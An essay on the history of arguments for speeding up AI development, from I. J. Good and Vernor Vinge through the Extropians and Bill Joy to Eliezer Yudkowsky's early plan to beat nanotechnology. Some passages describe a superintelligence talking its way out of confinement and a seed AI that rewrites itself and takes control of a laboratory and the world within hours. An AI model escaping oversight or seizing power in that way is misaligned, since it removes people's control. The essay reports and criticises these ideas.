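# Arguments for hastening AI development because human institutions are seen as inadequate

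## What the argument claims and who first made it

Since the 1960s, a few writers have argued that people should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) soon because human institutions are inadequate. Institutions are the bodies and rules by which people decide and act together, such as governments, regulators, treaties, courts, firms and markets. In its simplest form, the argument is that people govern dangerous technology badly and that more capable minds would govern it better, or at least arrive in time to help, so people should build those minds sooner than they otherwise would.

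Most of these writers had in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Many of the early ones spoke of the Singularity, by which they meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the changes that follow it. They often hoped to escape an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be an existential risk too, so anyone who wants superintelligence soon has to address alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend.

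### Three versions of the argument

The deadline argument holds that superintelligence must arrive in time to prevent a catastrophe from some other technology. Suppose a foreseeable technology, such as self-replicating weapons, will eventually kill most people unless it is held back, and that treaties and police can't do this for long but a superintelligence could. Someone who expects such weapons in twenty years and superintelligence in twenty-five then has a reason to try to bring superintelligence forward by six years. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned this way about nanotechnology around 2000.

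The argument requires that a catastrophe be likely, that institutions be unable to stop it, that AI be able to, and that a hurried AI be less dangerous than the catastrophe it would prevent. An example with invented numbers shows why the last premise matters. Suppose the other catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of striking in any one year, and that a superintelligence would end that danger on arrival but, if built today, would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Building today then gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If another year of alignment work would cut the AI's own risk to 18 per cent, waiting is better, because it gives a chance of 0.99 × 0.82, or about 81 per cent. If the extra year would cut the risk only to 19.5 per cent, waiting gives 0.99 × 0.805, a little under 80 per cent, and building today is better. Inadequate institutions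 therefore justify haste only if the yearly danger they fail to contain outweighs the safety that a year of preparation would add.

The steward argument is that an AI would govern, coordinate or advise better than human institutions do. For example, two states that would both disarm if they could trust each other might accept an AI as the inspector. The argument doesn't depend on a deadline, but each year without such an AI prolongs the harm done by bad government. It rests on the assumptions that governing well is largely a matter of intelligence and coordination, that the AI would use its abilities on people's behalf, and that people would take its advice or hand it power. The assumption about intelligence is weaker than it looks, because legislatures often deadlock when their members want different things, and a cleverer adviser wouldn't change what they want.

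People who make the non-interference argument regard governments as too incompetent or too harmful to have any say over the pace of AI. They need not believe that AI will be wise. If a licensing office spent five years delaying a system that could have found a new antibiotic, they would blame the office for the patients who died in the meantime. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and favours the fastest possible technological progress, draws heavily on this reasoning. The argument opposes slowing AI down, but it supports speeding AI up only if one also believes that developers left to themselves will move fast and do less damage than regulators would.

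These arguments can conflict. On the steward argument, a single AI that coordinates all of humanity is the best outcome, but it is close to the worst for anyone who distrusts central power. If a state crash programme were the fastest route to superintelligence, someone facing a deadline should want one, while an opponent of government interference should not. They can also disagree about how long to wait. A steward with the wrong goals could be worse than the parliament it replaced, which is a reason to wait until alignment works, but someone with a deadline may have to accept an AI that nobody fully trusts. A treaty that contained the catastrophe behind the deadline would remove the deadline argument but leave complaints about regulators unaffected.

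### I. J. Good and "the survival of man"

The idea that a machine might make up for the failings of politics is older than the argument for hastening AI development. Triclot (2010) recounts in *La machine à gouverner* that the Dominican friar Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book on control and communication, in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. The headline was "vers la machine à gouverner" (towards the governing machine). In the translation that opens *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, Dubarle imagined a time when such a machine would replace the "insufficiency" of the usual political minds and devices, "for better or worse, who knows?" He did not call for building it quickly in that sentence.

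Wiener warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a machine that can learn need not make the decisions that people would have made or would accept. He also thought that bureaus, armies and corporations were machines of flesh and blood, and that neither they nor machines of metal give the right answers to people who ask the wrong questions. This is awkward for the steward argument, because replacing a committee with a computer leaves the same people choosing what to ask it.

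The argument's urgency came from Irving John Good, a British mathematician. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to the IEEE Computer Society's profile, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician under Alan Turing and others at the codebreaking centre Bletchley Park, and helped design a version of Colossus, an early electronic computer.

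He defined an ultraintelligent machine, which would now be called a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. He wrote that there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Once the first such machine existed, people would never have to invent anything again, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

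As Good reasoned, a machine better than people at everything would be better than people at improving machines. But an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, and Good gave no argument that it would. He did guess that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

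Good also estimated the machine's value in money. Another writer had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at a minimum of £100 billion, and Good thought that a "megakeynes", a million times as much, might not be extravagant for the machine. At that value, even a small chance of success would justify almost any research budget. But he remarked in the same passage that "the sign is uncertain", and the calculation is useless without the sign, because if the machine might just as easily be worth minus a megakeynes, the same reasoning would justify spending lavishly to prevent it.

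Good never quite explained why survival should depend on the machine, or why it had to come early. He came closest when he remarked that it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the ones they created themselves. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had said more about what he thought was wrong with human institutions. He expected suitably motivated machines to make useful political and economic suggestions. He wrote that they would have an advantage over human committees, because committees have to communicate through the slow medium of speech, whereas machines could link up and act as one. He wanted there eventually to be a single such oracle, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines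 would presumably meet at a summit and decide to merge, which he called "a possible route to world government".

That is a steward argument, and a cheerful one, with a large hole in it. Good took it for granted that machines built by two hostile governments would agree where the governments could not, and that both governments would then let the merger go ahead. His dates did no better. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that the machine would come within the twentieth century. (His guess about the design, a vast artificial neural network trained by positive and negative reinforcement, has aged much better.)

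He also saw dangers in the explosion. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had said that it might lead to Utopia "or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The problem of how to do this is now called the alignment problem. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

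James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who visited Good's friends in Virginia after his death, reports that Good later reversed his famous sentence about survival. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an online extract from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, quotes a short autobiography that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, when he received the Computer Pioneer Award. In it, Good recalled the sentence as his words "during the Cold War" and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

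The evidence for this is thin but decent. Nobody read the autobiography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of thirty years. The IEEE Computer Society confirms the award and its date, but its profile of Good does not include the remark. Barrat can be loose with details, and gives Good's year of birth as 1915 where the profile has December 1916. But he quotes the passage at length, it repeats a line about man and the *deus ex machina* from the 1965 paper, and the fear in it matches what Good had said in print in 1959. It is reasonable to accept that Good wrote it, though he expressed a suspicion rather than a firm change of mind. The reason he gave matters more than the change of word. In 1962 he treated rivalry between states as a difficulty that the machines would remove for us, but by 1998 he saw it as the reason nobody would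 be able to control them.

### Vernor Vinge and the futility of bans

Competition is also central to the other founding text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wrote the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and it gave the Singularity its modern meaning. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He followed Good's reasoning but did not share the hope that a machine that intelligent would be docile, and wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

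Vinge granted that the Singularity might be impossible, but he thought that if it could happen, it would, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He also doubted that confinement or built-in rules would work. A mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would talk its way out, and rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it weaker than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

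The claim is that institutions such as states and firms cannot hold one another to an agreement when breaking it is to their advantage. If ten governments ban a line of research, each gains by cheating, and gains more the better the other nine comply. Vinge gave no historical cases. The only bans he mentioned are fictional, and he cited just one, from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He also didn't distinguish preventing a technology from delaying it. An imperfect ban might still delay the technology by ten years, which may be all that people who want time to work on alignment are seeking.

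Vinge's claim that bans are futile does not by itself support hastening AI development. That conclusion needs another premise, for instance that it matters who arrives first and one's own side would do it better, or that a worse disaster is coming, and Vinge offered neither. He listed human extinction among the possible results and admitted that he would be more comfortable contemplating these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, where a small action might have large effects, but conceded that the right action might not be clear. He suggested more attention to intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to make people smarter. By the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he had given up hope that this would be clearly safer, since it might create "a rather sinister elite".

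Twelve years later, Vinge made a claim that sounds much more like an argument for haste. In a talk for the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon", though by no means certain. In a talk for USENIX that April, he had called it the most likely "of the non-disasters". If most of the alternatives are catastrophic, one might conclude that we should try to reach the Singularity quickly.

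The remark does not support that, because a deadline argument would require a Singularity to make catastrophe less probable. Vinge says only that if humanity avoids catastrophe, a Singularity is the most probable outcome, and he concedes in the next line of the Accelerating Change notes that the Singularity itself could be catastrophic. He still called banning research an exercise in futility, but he hoped for a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years. He found it very hard to be optimistic about a "hard takeoff", which might be over in less than a hundred hours. One way he imagined a hard takeoff beginning was as the climax of a military arms race.

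He repeated the judgement for years. Vinge (2010) still kept to his window of 2005 to 2030. In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that a return to nuclear stand-off, made worse by environmental stress, could very plausibly destroy civilisation. He used this danger to argue for settlements beyond the Earth and a cheaper way of reaching orbit, not for faster AI development.

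## The Extropians: progress without the state

The Extropians, a libertarian movement that formed around the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, thought that governments should not try to hold technology back at all. Vinge, by contrast, thought that governments could not stop the Singularity, and he did not welcome that conclusion. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. They made an early form of the non-interference argument, though through the 1990s they applied it more to drugs and gene therapy than to AI.

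### Max More and the mailing list

The founder, Max More, was a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California and changed his name from Max O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving. He and Tom Morrow published the magazine's first issue in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Bostrom thinks the institute's email list probably mattered more than its conferences, because many people first met transhumanist ideas through the list.

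The Observer (1995) described the members as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) called privatising the air a typically Extropian answer to ecological damage. More told its reporter that research on self-organising systems pointed to the need for "a system without people in the middle". (The philosopher Nick Land would later embrace a similar leaderless process without expecting it to serve people.)

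### How spontaneous order became a case against regulation

The Extropians based their case against government on a theory of knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued in 1945 that nobody can run an economy well from the centre, because the knowledge required is scattered among millions of people who each know a little about their own circumstances. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. Hayek used the term "spontaneous order" for an order that arises in this way, from people following common rules, without anyone designing it.

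In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) built on this. He argued that much of what a producer knows is tacit, so she couldn't explain it to an official even if she wanted to. Government statistics contain large errors and are out of date by the time anyone can use them. Prices avoid both problems, provided that people respect one another's property and that thieves and cheats pay restitution. More left open whether meeting these conditions required a state.

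More then applied the argument to technology. If officials cannot plan an industry, they can hardly plan how to remake the human body, where nobody yet knows what will work. People find out by trying things on themselves and sharing what they discover. On this view, a regulator who forbids the experiments also prevents anyone from learning whether the ban was justified. More wanted to repeal the rules on research, genetic self-modification and drugs that enhance the mind, and thought that abolishing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, would be a good start. He blamed the agency for many thousands of premature deaths a year, but gave no calculation and referred readers to the economist Milton Friedman.

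The argument so far is only that officials should leave progress alone. The Extropians also wanted progress to be fast, because of what they valued. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition, under which transhumanists seek the "continuation and acceleration" of the evolution of intelligent life. Anyone who expects technology to cure ageing will also count the deaths that each year of delay would cause.

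Hayek's argument is strong against central planning, but it doesn't apply to every regulation. A ministry would need knowledge it can't get to set the output of every factory, but it needs to know very little to forbid the sale of nerve gas. Drug licensing falls somewhere in between. More's argument also works best for experiments whose risks fall on the experimenter. He accepted that nobody should interfere with anyone else's path and that polluters should bear the costs they impose, but his main remedy for violations was restitution, which would be impossible if a superintelligence with the wrong goals killed everyone.

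### The principles soften, and AI stays in the background

The movement's creed grew politically milder as More revised it. Version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles*, from 1995, looked forward to a pure free market, which it said did not yet exist, and listed democracy alongside tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism among the systems that people were leaving behind. In version 3.0, More (1998) replaced the principle of spontaneous order with one called "open society", which stood for free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power. This version treated law and government as possible means to happiness and progress.

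The change took two years of argument on the mailing list. More (1996) first planned to replace spontaneous order with "self-ownership", which would include free markets. More (1998) then told members he wanted the new version to feel "more sober", and his October 1998 post announced the switch to open society. The 1998 text still rejected "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts".

AI had a modest place in these writings. In the 1991 essay, it was mainly another example of spontaneous order: the brain has no central processor, neural networks organise themselves in response to feedback, and computer programs could bid against one another for memory. Versions 2.6 and 3.0 list AI among promising technologies that range from genetic engineering to migration off the planet. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, dropped it from the list but kept "intelligent agents" and "artificial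 life". Version 2.6 mentions the Singularity only as something some Extropians expected.

The Extropians' principles even count against the steward argument. Max More maintained in 1991 that central planners could not coordinate an economy, however much computing power they had, and the single oracle that Good wanted to place under the United Nations could easily have become such a planner. The *Principles* also condemned the faith that some outside force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", would solve people's problems. A benevolent superintelligence seems to be another such force. An Extropian could consistently want AI soon, but as a tool for people to use and absorb, not a ruler.

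### Doubts about the Singularity, and bets on policy

Sympathisers disagreed about whether a superintelligence would transform the world quickly. In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist and a regular on the mailing list, hosted a symposium on Vinge's paper. Max More wrote that the step from human-level AI to far cleverer AI might take decades or even centuries, since human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money and cooperation from firms and other people, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He therefore expected a surge rather than a Singularity. Extropians usually deplored the slowness of institutions, but here More gave it as the reason change would stay gradual.

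Hanson challenged an assumption Good had never defended, that gains in intelligence would speed up. He argued that they need not, because an engineer who becomes cleverer will make the easiest improvements first, and the remaining ones will be harder. He pointed out that IQ scores had risen at a steady rate throughout the century, and that computers had made engineers far more capable without making chips improve any faster.

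The novelist David Brin came closest to a deadline argument. He thought that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly to nations, groups and individuals that humanity needed to become saner and wiser fast, and he called the alternative to a Singularity too awful to accept. But he praised institutions such as science, justice, democracy and free markets as great innovations, all of which depend on open information that lets people hold one another to account. He warned that if Westerners came to mistrust even their best institutions, their civilisation might break apart before it achieved its aims.

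Hanson himself wanted to repair institutions. More's 1991 essay had praised Hanson's plan for betting markets on disputed scientific questions, in which the odds would inform policy and people with careless opinions would lose money. In 2000 Hanson extended the plan into a form of government that he called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on how high it would be if a given bill passed and if it did not. If traders predicted a score of 62 with a bill to license AI laboratories and 60 without it, the bill would become law.

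Futarchy would fix the ignorance that More complained of without removing the government, and it might well produce more regulation. One difficulty is that someone has to choose the measure of welfare. Another is that governments tend to pass emergency laws in bad times, so a useful law can look harmful because traders associate it with those times. The market would also be poor at pricing the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it will happen.

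### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long attack on technological optimism by Bill Joy, the cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Their products could copy themselves, so a single accident might spread everywhere. They also required knowledge rather than rare materials or large plants, so small groups could misuse them. He considered a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but rejected it because it might attack the biosphere. The only realistic course he saw was relinquishment, which meant giving up research on the technologies that are too dangerous.

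He cited as precedents the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with large civilian markets. Inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, inventors would need new protection for their secrets, and scientists would need a code of conduct and the courage to report one another.

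Like More, Joy had little confidence in human institutions. He thought that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", driven by competition and profit, and concluded that they should not build what they could not manage. Distrust of institutions can therefore lead people either to oppose regulation or to want the research stopped, depending on whether they mainly distrust regulators or markets.

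One of the passages that worried Joy came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* was on the Extropians' reading list. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robots would outcompete people for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought humans probably had some protection because governments interfere with markets, especially by collecting taxes. If he was right, the state that the Extropians wanted to shrink would help keep people alive.

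More replied in May in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and weapons. He noted that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although they were frightening and comparatively easy to detect. He argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". More concluded that it was "imperative to accelerate the development of advanced technologies in open societies" so that those societies could defend themselves.

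This is an argument for a race, which goes well beyond asking governments to keep out of the way, and whether it holds depends on the technology. Faster work on decoding and disabling engineered germs helps the defender, but faster work on AI is less obviously defensive, because the defender's own system may escape control. More took that danger seriously and called for further thought about how to limit a runaway superintelligence, but he also thought the prospect of AI seemed to recede with every step forward. He proposed that people absorb advances in computing as quickly and continuously as possible, so that machines never became a separate power. He did not explain why people would be able to absorb these advances as fast as others made them.

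More and Joy had each chosen historical examples that suited his argument. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty but secretly built a huge weapons programme, which supports More. But President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and eight had them when More wrote. Neither set of controls fully worked, but the nuclear ones at least seem to have delayed the spread of weapons.

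More's ethical argument does not depend on this history. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity" that relinquishment would prolong. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he said, it would not necessarily be right, because he found mere survival inadequate. A reader who cares more about survival can accept his whole case that treaties are weak and still reject his conclusion.

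Others who rejected Joy's remedy drew different conclusions. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed with More that the technologies were inevitable, but Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In a February 2001 post to the Extropians' list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose fellow Singularitarians had a rule against suppressing technology, said that Joy's threats were more or less real but Joy's remedies were unworkable. But *Wired* printed replies from 85 readers, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), another post to the list, reported with disappointment that most were favourable to Joy.

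### The proactionary principle

By 2004 the Extropians had a broader target, the precautionary principle, which in its usual form allows regulators to restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. That February the Extropy Institute held a conference about it, the Vital Progress Summit. Max More drew on the discussions to write a replacement, *The Proactionary Principle*, which begins from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity".

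The principle, as reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), requires regulators to judge risks by the available science, not popular perception, and to count both the costs of a restriction and the opportunities it destroys. Any measure must be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. A later text of *The Proactionary Principle* has nine components, the first of which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. These requirements are far less radical than abolishing the FDA. A drug regulator that also counted the patients who would die waiting could follow the principle and still refuse a licence.

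That last demand is the most persuasive part. Econlib (2007), an economics website, praised More for seeing that progress lost to a ban is as real a loss as visible damage. Officials have an incentive to overlook this loss because newspapers report on people harmed by a bad drug but seldom on people who suffer because a drug they need doesn't exist or isn't allowed.

The principle's criteria conflict, however, when applied to AI. Regulators following it would give priority to immediate and more certain threats, which would have placed a hostile superintelligence near the bottom of the list in 2004, but also to irreversible harm, which would place it at the top. The burden of proof causes a similar conflict. Suppose the best evidence gives a planned system a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A government could not prove the system dangerous, since it is probably safe, yet a restriction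 in proportion to the probability and size of the harm would be severe.

More also treated human inadequacy as a reason for freedom rather than against it. In a passage that the blog post *proactionary principle* (2013) appears to quote from him, he says that people already suffer from "an undeveloped capacity for rational decision making", and that prohibition would stunt it further by denying them the chance to learn from experiments. This is a good argument where people survive their mistakes, but not for a technology whose first serious failure might leave no one to learn from it.

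### The democratic objections

The media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron challenged the libertarian account of progress in their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology". Their main targets were *Wired* and the West Coast technology business, which they accused of combining hippie ideas of freedom with free-market economics and forgetting that public money had built much of California's prosperity and that the US military had funded the early internet. They also argued that the promised freedom would go mostly to those who could afford it, and favoured a mixed economy in which the state, companies and amateurs all contributed.

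Joy's career supports Barbrook and Cameron on the history. He recalls in his essay that Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency, employed him to put the operating system he had worked on, Berkeley Unix, on the internet. Louis Rossetto, who ran *Wired*, replied that Barbrook and Cameron were ignorant of economics and that Europe lagged behind because of its heavy state. He had a point, since a government may be good at paying for research but bad at licensing the results. But this supports only the complaint about regulators. If public money speeds up invention, someone who wants AI sooner has a reason to want a more active state.

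The sociologist James Hughes made his criticism from inside transhumanism. He became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded in 1998 for transhumanists of every political view. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes defended what he called democratic transhumanism. He agreed with More that people should be free to alter their own bodies, but argued that democratic governments have to make the technologies safe and available to everyone. Otherwise the rich would get them first, and a frightened public would demand bans. On this view, good regulation makes fast progress politically possible.

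A libertarian can answer that a state strong enough to guarantee enhancement could also impose it. Bostrom records in his history that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Hughes replied by combining public provision with a firm right to control one's own body, which meets the objection only as long as governments respect that right.

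Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who spent years criticising transhumanists on his blog, thought the trouble was how they talked about technology. He argued that "technology" is many particular projects, each of which benefits some people and puts others at risk, rather than a single thing that can go faster or slower. Democratic politics is how those people argue about who gets what. Anyone who describes progress as a force that can only be hastened or obstructed takes the decision away from them while claiming that nobody is making one. In the case of AI, the people who own the laboratories will decide which systems to build if the state does not.

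Max More could reply that his open society included plenty of discussion, and that majorities have often voted to suppress things that harmed nobody. He would let people try any idea "with the consent of those involved", which is a reasonable rule for a drug that one person takes. But a superintelligence would involve everyone alive, and the Extropians proposed no way of getting their consent.

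## Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to build AI before nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky began posting to the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager, and his case for speed soon became more urgent than Max More's. While More wanted governments to leave progress alone, Yudkowsky came to think that governments, or anyone else who obtained nanotechnology, would use it to destroy humanity, probably before 2015. He wanted people to build a superintelligence first because he thought nothing else was likely to save humanity.

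Yudkowsky favoured haste before he saw nanotechnology as a deadline. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a November post to the list, announced a web page called "Staring into the Singularity", which gave an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, predicted a Singularity in about 2025. He estimated that the human brain needed 10¹⁷ operations a second, while computers of the time managed 10¹². If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, they would catch up in about 25 years. Computers would then do the research themselves, so the next doubling would take eighteen months, the one after that nine, then four and a half, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. He admitted in the same letter that these arguments were "totally implausible". He did not yet treat nanotechnology as a threat,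 because he expected the era of merely human intelligence to end before nanotechnology became familiar.

By September 1998 Yudkowsky saw nanotechnology as a threat. He told the list that the world was unstable and that people could effectively choose only between dying in a nuclear war or nanowar and reaching the Singularity. That December he gave his main reason for hurrying as "to beat the nanotechnologists", in a remark quoted by Billy Brown, another member of the list. He said he couldn't even try to slow them down, because that would only mean that Saddam Hussein got the technology instead of Zyvex, a company trying to build molecular machines. A few months later he wrote that the rush had nothing to do with the meaning of life, and that as an altruist he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years, as long as humanity survived to create it.

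### Why he expected a nanowar

Yudkowsky feared the assembler, a machine that the engineer Eric Drexler had made famous in the 1980s. It would build objects molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. The best-known danger was "grey goo", in which escaped assemblers turn everything they touch into copies of themselves. In *Major Technologies*, a January post, Yudkowsky (1999) named grey goo as one of the most likely ways for humanity to die. By November he had stopped worrying about it, because he thought any half-sane designer could prevent it. He worried instead about nanowar, war fought with self-replicating or molecular-scale weapons.

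Yudkowsky thought somebody would build the weapons whatever the inventors wanted. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected that if Zyvex succeeded, the US government would confiscate the technology and then either conquer the world or try to keep the secret. If the secret got out, a rival might launch a nuclear strike before the Americans could use their advantage. As far as he could see, every scenario ended in a dictatorship or a nanowar. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) added that individuals would try to hack into the weapons or seize power, though he admitted that he found the details of the collapse hard to picture.

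Yudkowsky drew his evidence mostly from history. He maintained that people always use technologies with military potential, and his reading about the two world wars persuaded him that nations in a real war fight with every tool they have. The Second World War fits this claim poorly, because Germany ended it with large stocks of nerve gas that it had never used in battle. Yudkowsky did have an explanation for the more obvious counterexample, which is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

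A country might start a nuclear war if it could win by surprise, but the other side's weapons would survive the attack and destroy it in return, and neither side can easily build a decisive advantage in secret. In January 1999, Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would remove these restraints. States could develop it with less visible preparation, a first strike would be more likely to succeed, and the attacker would gain more, presumably because it could use precise weapons to take a country without ruining it. The weapons would also be far more destructive. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to building them might strike while it still could.

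Yudkowsky took much of this from Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which he called the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. Gubrud's main point was that self-copying factories would make military build-ups fast and cheap. Suppose two countries can each double their arsenals every month. If one starts three months late, it has an eighth as many weapons as the other. Both therefore have a reason to start early, and the one ahead has a reason to attack before the other catches up.

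Gubrud wanted an international security system with arms control and inspection, although he conceded that it would need unprecedented cooperation. He did not conclude that anyone should hurry to build AI, and he thought that military production run by advanced AI would be destabilising in the same way as assemblers. He also wrote that no one was close to building an assembler and that a small team could not do it in the near term. Yudkowsky agreed with Gubrud about the danger but not about the solution. One of his rules in the Plan was "Don't meddle", meaning that people should not get sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics.

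Members of the list challenged him on how the technology would arrive. Brown pointed out that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, and he expected nanotechnology to develop in small steps, so that no group would ever be far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky agreed that it would probably start out primitive but thought this was worse, because many competitors would fight with half-finished weapons, whereas a single group with perfect nanotechnology could take over the world without much fuss. When the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg questioned whether the first group to succeed would try to keep the technology for itself, Yudkowsky replied that naive researchers would publish and somebody else would try to monopolise it. He expected gradual progress to lead to war and sudden progress to lead to conquest, which left hardly any safe way to develop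 the technology. This explains his pessimism, which did not depend on evidence about which kind of progress was likelier.

### The dates and the plan

In March 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of "making it" at no more than 30 per cent, in a post quoted in a reply by den Otter, a libertarian on the list. In the same post, he said 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI, meaning an AI that starts below human level and improves its own design until it exceeds that level. He expected nanowar before 2015, at least five years too early for the AI to prevent it. At the most optimistic, his own project might succeed in 2006, but nanowar could come as early as 2003, three years before that.

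The Plan, which he published on 1 January 2000, set out the dates more systematically. He dated each technology in what he called CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time, meaning the year it would arrive if work continued at the present pace and none of the other technologies came first to help. His median date for nanotechnology had been 2012, with a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, but reports of breakthroughs and new investment had led him to bring the median forward to 2010 or earlier. He put AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) at 2040.

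He used these dates to decide which projects could still be finished before nanotechnology. He ruled out uploading because he thought it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and hard to speed up. He thought AI was only ten years behind and that money and effort would speed it up fairly easily. He therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005. He stressed that this was the probable deadline, not the most likely date.

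The dates had weaker support than the plan built on them. When asked where 2020 came from, Yudkowsky said it was how long AI researchers would take "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things. He had attributed the 2040 date for uploading to an article by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. After den Otter checked the article and could not find the date, Yudkowsky looked again and agreed that the article was about mapping the brain's wiring, not uploading. He said he still seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 from somewhere, and he put 2040 in the Plan five months later.

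To meet the deadline, he proposed creating an AI industry. A small group would write the core of an AI and give the code away, as the makers of the Linux operating system had done, and companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper. Competition would then improve it as fast as the web had grown, until a research team could use the results to build a seed AI. He estimated that the project could start with $100,000 and keep going for at least three years with $300,000. He soon dropped much of this plan. After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note to the Plan explaining that a private team might do the whole job with fewer resources.

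The AI was supposed to prevent the nanowar by becoming powerful enough to stop anyone from fighting one. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, described how he hoped this would go. A seed AI starts running on the world's spare computers on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning it begins to rewrite itself wholesale, by ten it controls a small laboratory in the institute's basement, by eleven its assemblers have spread through the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity happens. Nobody outside one room knows beforehand. He was describing a hope and not a prediction, but it shows how much he expected of the machine. It would have to master in an hour the technology that he feared nations would take a decade to develop, and then use it more kindly than they would. (He also thought that the AI's design should not be put to a vote.)

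### Comparing the odds

Yudkowsky called his method of choosing between policies "navigation". For each possible action, you estimate the probability of every future that might follow, multiply it by the value of that future, and add up the results. The action with the highest total is the best. A future's probability therefore matters less than how much you can change that probability. A catastrophe with a 90 per cent chance of happening is not worth working on if nothing you do will affect it.

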